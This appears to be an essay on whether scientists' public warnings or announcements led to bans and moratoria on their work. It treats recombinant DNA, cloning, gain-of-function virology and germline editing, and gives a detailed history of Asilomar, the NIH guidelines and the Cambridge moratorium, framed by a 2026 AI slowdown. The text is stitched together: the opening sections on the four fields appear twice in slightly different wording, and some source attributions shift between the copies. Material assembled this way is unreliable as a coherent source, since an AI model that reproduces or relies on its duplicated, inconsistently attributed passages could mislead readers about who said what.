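# When technologists' own publicity led to bans on their research

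## Publicity, bans and the four research fields

Scientists and engineers have several times drawn public attention to their own research, by warning about it or announcing a result, after which governments, funders or their own colleagues halted, regulated or banned it. The best-known cases come from biology: recombinant DNA in the 1970s, human reproductive cloning around 2000, gain-of-function virology since 2011 and human germline editing since 2015. Historians and policy scholars disagree about how much the publicity contributed to the restrictions. It is also unclear why some fields were banned permanently while others were halted temporarily or allowed to continue under new rules. Both questions now matter for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because its leading developers publicly called for a slowdown in September 2026.

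Two episodes in which scientists spoke publicly about their own work had very different outcomes. In July 1974 the molecular biologist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, then issued safety guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No federal bill on the subject became law. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited twins. Two years later China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in serious cases, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of national laws on reproductive technology.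 But Berg's group was asking for restraint before the experiments went ahead, while He was reporting something he had already done to two children, so we can't conclude much about publicity from this contrast alone.

People inside these fields have drawn the causal conclusion anyway. Reporters asked Berg whether he regretted speaking up, given the pause and the threats of regulation that came after, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). His colleague James Watson had no doubts, and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Regret of that kind makes sense only if silence would have led somewhere else, which is the thing that needs showing. (Whether a given ban was wise is a separate matter. A ban can be a mistake or a success whatever brought it about.)

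### The four techniques and the objections to them

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early experiments they spliced a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the gene as it multiplied. Much of the worry arose because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. People feared that a harmless laboratory microbe might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make a toxin or cause cancer, and then infect the people working with it. Some also objected on moral grounds, though this was less prominent at first. In 1980 the heads of three American religious bodies wrote to President Carter about "those who would play God".

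Reproductive cloning means making a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person. The usual method, nuclear transfer, replaces an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell, so that the embryo carries the genes of whoever supplied the cell. Scottish scientists used it to make Dolly the sheep. Research cloning begins with the same step, but scientists study the embryo or take its cells and don't intend a pregnancy. A carelessly worded law against one kind of cloning can therefore ban the other. Critics of reproductive cloning feared that the children would be deformed or age prematurely. They also objected to the practice itself, because it seemed to them to turn procreation into manufacture, or to create people to serve someone else's purposes.

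Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The policy dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. In 2011 two groups reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. The objections were almost entirely about physical harm, from a laboratory escape or deliberate misuse. The researchers replied that the work was needed to prepare for natural outbreaks.

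Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or early embryos, and these changes can be inherited (Center for Genetics and Society, *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*, 2024). The usual tool is CRISPR, a molecular system that lets researchers alter DNA precisely and fairly easily. An error would affect the child's whole development and could pass to later generations. Some opponents would object even to flawless editing. A Council of Europe recommendation asserted a right to inherit a genome that "has not been tampered with".

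Disputes over physical harm unfold differently from disputes over morality. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US commission then considering cloning, the physician and policy scholar Robert Cook-Deegan observed that scientists could test the supposed dangers of recombinant DNA. But no experiment could settle the moral standing of a fetus, and Congress fought over fetal research year after year. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) classified twelve moratoria partly by this difference. "Risk-management" halts allow time to assess and control a danger. In "principled-conflict" halts, at least some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences, so they have little use for a risk assessment. The third type, the bargaining halt, belongs mainly to diplomacy. Herzog and Parson classed recombinant DNA and gain-of-function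 research as risk management and cloning as mixed.

I would not push the distinction too far.

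## Publicity, bans and the four research fields

Scientists and engineers have several times publicized their own research, by warning about it or announcing a result, and governments, funders or their own colleagues have then halted, regulated or banned it. Four of the best-known cases come from biology: recombinant DNA in the 1970s, human reproductive cloning around 2000, gain-of-function virology since 2011 and human germline editing since 2015. It is not obvious how much the publicity contributed to these restrictions, or why some fields were banned permanently while others were halted temporarily or allowed to continue under rules. Both questions now matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the leading developers of those models publicly called for a slowdown in September 2026.

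Scientists' public statements about their own work were followed by safety guidelines in one case and a criminal ban in another. In July 1974 the molecular biologist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of the work, then issued safety guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No federal bill on the subject became law. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited twins. Two years later China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in serious cases, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison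 of national laws on reproductive technology. But Berg's group was asking for restraint, and He was reporting something he had already done to two children, so we can learn little about publicity on its own from comparing them.

Participants have drawn causal conclusions anyway. Berg faced questions about whether he regretted speaking up, given the pause and the threats of regulation that came after, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). His colleague James Watson had no doubts, and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Regret of that kind makes sense only if silence would have led somewhere else, and that is the thing that needs showing. (Whether a given ban was wise is a separate matter.)

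### The four techniques and the objections to them

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In an early experiment they put genes for antibiotic resistance into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the genes and used them. Much of the worry arose because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. The fear was that a harmless laboratory microbe might gain the ability to make a toxin or cause cancer, and then infect the people working with it. Some objections were moral, and in 1980 the leaders of three American religious bodies wrote to President Carter about "those who would play God". The physician and policy scholar Robert Cook-Deegan recounts this in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, his 1997 paper for the US commission then considering cloning.

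Reproductive cloning means making a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person. The usual method, nuclear transfer, moves the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, so the embryo carries the genes of whoever supplied the cell. Scottish scientists used this method to make Dolly the sheep. Research cloning begins with the same step, but the embryo is used for study or as a source of cells, not to start a pregnancy. Because the two share this step, a carelessly worded law against one can also prohibit the other. Critics of reproductive cloning feared that the children would have deformities and age prematurely, according to Herzog and Parson (2016) in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*. These critics also objected to the practice itself because they thought it turned procreation into manufacture.

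Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The policy dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. In 2011 researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. Critics mostly feared physical harm from a laboratory escape or deliberate misuse. The researchers replied that they were managing the risks and that the work would help prevent future outbreaks.

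The Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* (2024) defines germline editing as changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or early embryos so that children inherit the change. The usual tool is CRISPR, a molecular system for altering DNA precisely and fairly easily. An inserted gene must not cause a mishap at any point in embryonic or fetal development, and any error could pass to later generations. Some opponents would object even to flawless editing. Cook-Deegan quotes a Council of Europe recommendation asserting a right to inherit a genome that "has not been tampered with".

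Scientists could test the supposed dangers of recombinant DNA, as Cook-Deegan observed, but no experiment could settle the moral standing of a fetus, and Congress fought over fetal research for two decades. Herzog and Parson distinguish fear of physical harm from moral objection in their classification of twelve moratoria. A "risk-management" halt allows time to assess and control a danger. In a "principled-conflict" halt, at least some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences, so evidence of safety does not change their minds. Herzog and Parson class recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research as risk management, and cloning as a mixture of the two.

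The distinction is less clear than that suggests. Researchers can check whether a weakened bacterium survives outside the laboratory, but they have no comparable way to measure the chance that someone will misuse a published method. Herzog and Parson point out that the safety rules for both recombinant DNA and flu research did not cover misuse. People also use one kind of objection in place of the other. The US commission on cloning called the practice "morally unacceptable" in 1997 but relied heavily on health risks to the child, because its members had trouble agreeing about the ethics.

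### Kinds of publicity

Publicity here means any public statement by people in a field that draws attention to their own work. It can be a warning that the field may be dangerous, like the one from Berg's group, or an announcement that claims or promises a result. Examples of announcements are He Jiankui's report of gene-edited twins and the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov's 2019 statement to *Nature* that he intended to transfer edited embryos to patients.

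Most research becomes public through papers that scientists write for each other, and these can cause alarm unintentionally. The first recombinant DNA papers, in 1972, worried other biologists. Research also becomes public when colleagues openly object to it. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer campaigned against recombinant DNA research as too dangerous, and Berg (1976) complained in a letter that Sinsheimer was at the same time seeking money for a containment laboratory in which to do it.

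It seems plausible that these kinds of publicity push lawmakers in different directions, since a warning suggests that insiders have noticed a problem and may deal with it, while an announcement suggests that someone intends to go ahead. But the categories overlap. The 2011 flu results were first announced and then, some months later, published as two ordinary papers. Speakers also do not control how the public takes their statements.

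### Kinds of restriction

"Restriction" here means any prohibition, moratorium, funding bar or binding rule on research. Moratoriums include voluntary pauses by the researchers. The main forms of restriction differ in who can impose them and what it takes to undo them.

| Form | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Researchers themselves | Those who agree; others feel only peer pressure | The researchers declare it over |
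| Funding bar | A president, agency or legislature | Publicly funded work; private work stays legal | The same body reverses it or lets it lapse |
| Guidelines tied to funding | A funding agency | Grant holders; others may follow by choice | The agency amends them |
| Licensing | A regulator acting under a statute | Everyone doing the licensed activity | The regulator grants a licence, within the statute's limits |
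| Criminal prohibition | A legislature | Everyone under its law | The legislature changes the law |

One of Cook-Deegan's examples shows how much the last column matters. Mitochondria, small structures inside cells, carry a few genes of their own, and a mother with faulty ones puts all her children at risk. In 1995 researchers proposed moving the nucleus of such a woman's egg into a donor's egg. Her child would have the donor's mitochondria, and a daughter would pass them on, so this was a germline change, though hardly the kind that lawmakers had been worrying about. In the United States the NIH committee in charge could have taken up the proposal by deleting a phrase from its guidelines. The British licensing authority might have considered it, depending on how it read its statute. In Germany the procedure was probably a crime, and parliament would have had to rewrite the law. (Britain's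 Parliament later gave ministers a power to permit treatments of this sort by regulation.)

A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, and most of the forms in the table can serve as one. Herzog and Parson say that a moratorium needs a scope, a set of people who adopt it and are bound by it, and a condition for ending, which may be a date, an outside event or a vote. When that condition is vague, the halt can continue after the reasons for it are gone. Countries stopped dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea pending a scientific assessment, but the scientists never gave a clear answer, and the moratorium became a ban. In other cases, the halt was never really meant to be temporary. Cook-Deegan calls this "a ban I don't want to call a ban", referring to American limits on funding for fetal research. Since 1996, Congress has attached a bar on funding research that destroys embryos to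 each health budget, so a restriction that formally expires every year has lasted for decades. Private clinics kept working throughout, outside the government's view.

A prohibition is a legal ban with no end date, though it may still be reviewed. Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002*, for example, provides for a review of its operation every seven years. Workable regulation means rules that let the research continue and that officials can tighten or relax as evidence arrives. The recombinant DNA guidelines are the usual example.

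### Showing that publicity caused a restriction

Political scientists use process tracing for questions of this kind, looking for clues within a single case that favour one explanation over its rivals. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) calls it a fundamental tool of qualitative analysis but complains that scholars often apply it loosely. According to James Mahoney, the method can help establish that an event took place, that an outcome followed, and that the event was a cause of the outcome. The first two are easy to establish here.

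BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing*, a practitioners' guide, sorts clues by how strongly they support or rule out an explanation. An explanation that fails a "hoop" test is ruled out, but passing does not prove it. A "smoking gun" strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence does not refute it. A "straw in the wind" only makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely.

The order of events is a hoop test, because publicity cannot have created a rule that already existed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited using gene-edited embryos to create babies, but they contained no penalties, according to the Library of Congress (2018), and the related rules on fertility treatment set a maximum fine for institutions of about $4,300. He Jiankui's announcement therefore cannot explain why the practice was prohibited in China, but it might explain why it now carries a prison term. A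 claim that publicity "caused a ban" can be about the ban's existence, timing or severity, and the evidence may support one of these and not the others.

Britain's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it an offence, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. The Department of Health's explanatory notes (2001) refer to an existing government commitment and a High Court judgment of 15 November 2001, and do not give a scientist's announcement as the reason for the Act. The court held that embryos made by nuclear transfer fell outside the licensing law, so the regulator could not stop reproductive cloning by refusing a licence. The Act became law nineteen days after the judgment, which seems to explain its timing. Publicity about cloning may well have led to the earlier commitment, but that needs separate evidence.

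Stated reasons can mislead, since a politician can cite a famous scandal to justify something already decided. They are also sometimes brief. Ye writes in *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos* that the edited babies "prompted the Chinese legislature" to create the new crime, but also describes the official explanation of the crime as quite simple.

Investigators therefore need to check whether the rule was already being prepared before the publicity. The Chinese crime was part of a criminal-law amendment that was on the legislature's five-year plan and its annual plans for 2019 and 2020, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China* (2020). An amendment can be in preparation long before anyone thinks of adding a particular crime to it, so investigators have to date the embryo clause separately. Other events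 can also come between the publicity and the rule. The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function studies in October 2014, three years after the bird-flu announcement but only months after safety lapses at federal laboratories.

Germany and Denmark had made altering the human germline a crime by 1997, as Cook-Deegan noted, before anyone had announced a gene-edited child. Legislatures can evidently ban a technique without a scientist first announcing that he has used it.

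### The selection problem

A harder problem than those in any single case is that people remember these fields partly because restrictions followed. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, explain the problem with choosing cases by their outcome. In a constructed example with a full range of cases, each extra point on the supposed cause goes with 0.77 more points on the outcome. Among only the cases with high outcomes, the figure drops to 0.18. A real cause looks weak in that group because most of the cases that score low on it had high outcomes for some other reason.

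Histories of banned research can make publicity look more dangerous than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists in 50 fields speak out about their work, scientists in another 50 keep quiet, and governments ban five fields in each group. The ban rate is 10 percent either way, so publicity makes no difference. But someone who studies only the famous bans will find five fields, all publicized and all banned, and may conclude that speaking out leads to bans. They will miss the 45 fields where scientists spoke out and no ban followed, and the five that governments banned even though scientists kept quiet.

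The scholarly literature has some of the same slant. For practical reasons, Herzog and Parson included only moratoria that had been enacted and that other scholars had adequately described. They therefore left out the 2015 proposal to halt germline editing, and they counted eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering alone. There are omissions on the other side too. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) points to a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. Comparing fields that had similar publicity but different outcomes partly corrects for these omissions.

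Case histories can establish the sequence of events and the reasons people gave, but not how often publicity leads to a ban. Studies of press coverage and public opinion can show whether a statement reached people and changed their views, but separate evidence is needed to show that this led to a vote in a legislature. Measurements of what happened to papers, funding or researchers after a restriction show its effects but don't show how it came about.

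Comparing cases is the most direct way to study why outcomes differed, but there are few cases and they differ in many ways. The law professor Hank Greely, in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015), compared several attempts by scientists to pause their own research and concluded that he had too few examples to tell whether the approach works. The cases are also not independent. Guttinger (2017) describes how scientists modelled their 2015 call for a partial ban on germline editing on the recombinant DNA pause, so the two may resemble each other only because the later group followed the earlier example.

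## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1981: a warning that ended in guidelines

### From a telephone call to a public letter

The first halt in recombinant DNA research came three years before anyone publicly asked for one. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told her summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the controversy. Pollack pointed out that SV40 could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and that Berg's laboratory was about to put the virus's genes into a gut bacterium.

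Berg thought the objection outrageous at first, he says in an old recording used in the Distillations podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025). Then he asked around. Nobody had hard data, but he couldn't convince himself the risk was zero, and he doubted he had the right to take it on behalf of the people working near him. He stopped the experiment before the end of the year. Pollack and his colleague Joseph Sambrook drafted a letter about the hazard but never sent it, and the public heard almost nothing about it. In January 1973 Berg gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. The organisers made no effort to invite the press.

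Researchers could be discreet more easily while recombinant DNA was hard to make. Berg's method needed six enzymes, and Mertz doubted that any other laboratory had all of them. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis found that a single enzyme, EcoRI, left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, so any two pieces cut with it would join. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used it the next year to splice antibiotic-resistance genes and copy them in bacteria. When Boyer described this work at a scientific meeting in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards and, by a smaller majority, to publish their request. The request appeared in *Science* that September, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

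Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974 and announced its conclusions at a press conference on 18 July. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The committee said scientists could go ahead with a third kind, which put animal DNA into bacteria, but should "carefully weigh" it first. It also called for an international meeting and asked the NIH director to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines.

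These requests were narrow, which may be why they worked. Five years earlier, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith and his colleague James Shapiro had isolated a single bacterial gene, called a press conference and declared that the bad in their work far outweighed the good. They talked about eugenics and designer babies. An article in the *New York Times* belittled their argument, other scientists were hostile or amused, and research went on as before. Their warning was more frightening than the one from Berg's group, but there was little anyone could do in response. Berg's group named particular experiments and appealed to the agency that paid for most of them. Its members were also more senior, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered most.

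About two months before the warning, the public had heard a more hopeful account of the same research. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that Cohen, Boyer and Berg's student John Morrow had copied frog DNA in bacteria, and that bacteria might one day make insulin for diabetics. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford's licensing manager read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to patent the method. The university applied in November 1974, during the pause, although Cohen and Boyer had both signed Berg's letter.

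### The Asilomar meeting

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, about 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg decided the guest list himself. Sixteen journalists also attended, after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the military uses of gene splicing.

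The scientists disagreed about the dangers of bacteria they had not yet made. Three working groups had prepared reports. The plasmid group wanted an elaborate system of restrictions. The virus group thought existing safety rules for tumour viruses were enough for most experiments, but one member, Andrew Lewis, dissented because he wanted safer carriers first. James Watson had signed Berg's letter seven months earlier but now called for an end to the pause. Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed.

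On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists what might happen to them in court if somebody fell ill. One added that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study based partly on interviews with Berg and Baltimore, reports that this session frightened people into agreeing on something. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement and put it to a show of hands the next day. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. There was probably less agreement than the vote suggests. Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording, and later complained that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak.

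The NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the meeting ended and adopted the scientists' statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Berg's group had asked for the committee, the meeting and the guidelines, and it got all three, with scientists largely writing the guidelines themselves. The group's warning is much more clearly linked to these rules than to what city councils and Congress did afterwards.

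### How containment worked

The NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They prohibited a few experiments and allowed the rest under two sets of precautions, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, had championed the second set at Asilomar. He proposed breeding bacteria and viruses that could not live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. The National Library of Medicine describes the levels of precaution as follows:

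| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
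| EK2 | A K-12 strain so weakened that about one cell in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals |

Every permitted experiment had a P level and an EK level. Simple arithmetic shows why the NIH wanted both. One *E. coli* cell can become 100 billion in a day. If a whole EK2 culture of that size went down the drain, about 1,000 cells would be expected to survive, so a weakened strain still needed a careful laboratory around it. (The weakened strains later proved hardier than their designers had believed, according to Grace.)

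The hazard grades were educated guesses. At Asilomar, the working group on animal DNA had put "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert unsorted fragments of an animal's DNA into bacteria, in its highest hazard class. Mammalian DNA seemed the most suspect because it was more likely to carry something that could infect people. Nobody had measured this, and the rules made it difficult to do the experiments that could have settled the question.

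Because the rules were graded, researchers could look for ways around them. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer, who had founded Genentech in 1976, did not want to work in one, so he hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the restrictions on natural DNA did not cover. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, later confirmed that the controversy had changed the plan.

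Compliance was good but not perfect. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the bacteria for another month before destroying them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory at the time thought it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Baltimore, who was not a neutral witness because he had helped create the system, told Grace that private companies all obeyed the guidelines too, though none had to.

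The NIH's real power was over funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without authorisation. The NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years, as the ethicist LeRoy Walters recounts in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir.

### Cambridge stops the work

The most famous local fight began over Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had to go through the city's permit process. In February 1976 the university advertised a public meeting in a local paper's classified pages, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory on safety grounds, and scientists who shared their worries invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. In June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story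 headed "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary showed to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

Vellucci knew little about molecular biology but had a history of antagonizing Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He represented crowded industrial neighbourhoods that had long lived with other people's decisions about where to put dangerous work, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught on the job. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the mayor's lasting contribution was to turn gene splicing into a question of municipal public health. Massachusetts cities had wide powers over anything that might injure their residents' health, regardless of who funded it.

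The council held its hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH published its guidelines. Vellucci asked why anyone would do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. In July the council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA research, later extended by three months. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer, physicians, clerical workers and a former mayor.

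The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It visited laboratories and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February the council, including Vellucci, voted unanimously to make almost all of the board's recommendations law. The ordinance prohibited P4 experiments, required all other recombinant DNA experiments to follow the NIH guidelines and created a city committee to supervise the universities' own safety committees.

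Scientists did not see this as a victory at the time. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work the NIH rules allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their new laboratory was ready. The city's health commissioner acknowledged that he knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions, but he was unmoved. He suggested that if safe enough organisms did not exist, scientists had a good reason to create them.

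Berg's warning certainly contributed to the Cambridge moratorium. It led to the containment rules under which Harvard needed a P3 laboratory, and the laboratory required a permit, which gave residents a chance to object. But the moratorium also needed dissident biologists, a newspaper and Mayor Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university. Vellucci's temperament can't be the whole explanation, because Ann Arbor had acted before Cambridge did, and other cities acted afterward. New York's legislature went further and passed a bill to regulate the research, but the governor vetoed it.

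### Why the federal bills failed

Congress took up recombinant DNA research in early 1977. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed making the NIH guidelines compulsory, with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for violations. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the health subcommittee, wanted an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license and regulate laboratories. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills. Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own, and none of the others passed.

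New evidence about the risk played a part. A 1977 conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that researchers would not accidentally turn laboratory *E. coli* into a dangerous gut pathogen. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had wanted tighter restrictions than Berg's in 1974, wrote to the NIH director in April 1977 setting out the evidence for looser restrictions. In February 1978 Berg wrote that more than 250 studies using the technique had given no sign of harm. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a stray animal gene was unlikely to work in *E. coli*.

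But the evidence was less new than its promoters suggested. Two British scientists had reported at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid group's report had included similar calculations. Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb these findings. By 1977 molecular biologists had much more reason to pay attention, because the alternative was a federal commission.

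The scientists lobbied hard, and Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, a press report of the time, found it ironic that people who had first raised the alarm were now trying to remove the strictest provisions. They also feared that a federal law would leave cities and states free to impose harsher limits. In June 1977 the annual conference that had started the public controversy four years earlier produced a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, with 137 signatures, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason that sided with the scientists. Berg testified and travelled the country to speak at public meetings. Distillations attributes Kennedy's retreat to this opposition, and adds that the public's worst fears had not come true. The two explanations are difficult to separate because the people who knew most about the evidence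 also wanted to resume their research.

Berg gave Grace a different explanation many years later. He thought that people lost interest in banning the research once they saw its commercial prospects. Some people with a financial stake took sides. In August 1977, Fornell wrote in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (Fornell, 1977) that he preferred supervision by the federal health department to Kennedy's commission because the department would treat the "proprietary aspects of our programs" properly. He also offered to lobby. But the scientists' campaign was already well under way when Genentech announced its first human hormone in December 1977, and its bacterial insulin came the following year. Commercial hopes probably did more to keep regulation from returning than to defeat it in the first place.

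### Relaxing the rules

The NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for experiments with *E. coli*, and again in January 1980, when it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By about 1982 local institutions were handling what little supervision remained.

Relaxing the guidelines took longer than many scientists wanted. By early 1979 Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that the advisory committee had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Walters, who served three terms on that committee, thinks the 1976 guidelines were a problem more because they were hard to change than because they were strict. They had no clear procedure for revision, so a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. He also suspects that the prospect of a new federal agency made officials more cautious. If so, the bills in Congress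 delayed the research somewhat even though none passed.

In late 1978, to win acceptance for looser rules, the NIH also enlarged the committee that wrote them and added members with a wider range of views. In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organisers proposed abolishing the committee and making the guidelines voluntary. Distillations reports that the guidelines became voluntary in 1981, but Walters, who was much closer to the events, writes that Fredrickson and the committee's chairman preferred to relax them further and keep the committee. His account also fits better with the committee's later role in reviewing the first human gene therapy experiments.

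Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most. He admired both, so his estimate may be too low.

Local rules lasted longer. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for a site in 1980, its executives knew that Cambridge was stricter than its neighbours. They chose it anyway, partly because, as one of them wrote, the battle there "has been fought", while nobody could say what the surrounding towns would do. In fact, Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped write a new one. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when residents objected and the city seemed ready to ban the work. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had such regulations.

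Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry more than it hindered it. This is persuasive for companies about to spend millions on a building, but regulation was not the main attraction. Biogen's advisers insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard, and without a university, Cambridge might have waited a long time for its first biotechnology firm.

### Berg's judgement and Watson's

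Watson turned against the moratorium within months and stayed opposed to it. He called himself a "jackass" for having signed Berg's letter. In 1977 he wrote that the whole affair was "hopelessly overblown" and a tactical mistake, and compared it to the rush in the early 1960s to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came. He had earlier been more worried about laboratory hazards. When a Yale scientist suggested at the 1973 meeting that progress against cancer might be worth five or ten deaths, Watson answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments.

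The fallout shelter comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a shelter can be a sensible purchase even if no bombs fall. Grace points out that the scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think disaster was likely, and that a small chance of a very large harm can justify precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Scientists still disagree about whether those who urged caution should have known in 1974 that the chance was negligible.

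Berg was less consistent than Watson. In 1977 he told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and he would not say on television whether he would do it again. Later he was proud of it. He told Grace that scientists had earned more public trust by raising the dangers themselves, stopping work and accepting strict rules than they would have had if someone else had accused them. Baltimore agrees, and says that "things would have been a lot worse" otherwise.

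Watson's regret seems misplaced, because somebody would probably have raised the alarm without Berg's letter, perhaps after an accident. By 1973 the technique was simple enough for many laboratories to use. Two younger researchers, not Berg, pressed for a discussion of the hazards at that summer's meeting, and the activist group Science for the People was already campaigning about the social uses of genetics.

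Berg's account makes the outcome look more secure than it was. Warning of the hazards first gave scientists control of the NIH guidelines, but it did not protect them from the Cambridge council. It also helped their opponents, because nobody could dismiss the hazards as ignorant fantasy when the field's leaders had described them in *Science*. The field avoided a federal commission only after the same scientists had spent much of 1977 arguing that they no longer believed their own warning.

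### What Asilomar left out

Historians and social scientists object less to the warning than to the way the scientists then defined the problem as one of laboratory safety and solved it among themselves.

Science for the People sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the research alone, and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss it. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and the question of who controlled research, but did not. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who later sat on the Cambridge review board, criticised the meeting for looking only at experiments that scientists wanted to do and ignoring commercial uses.

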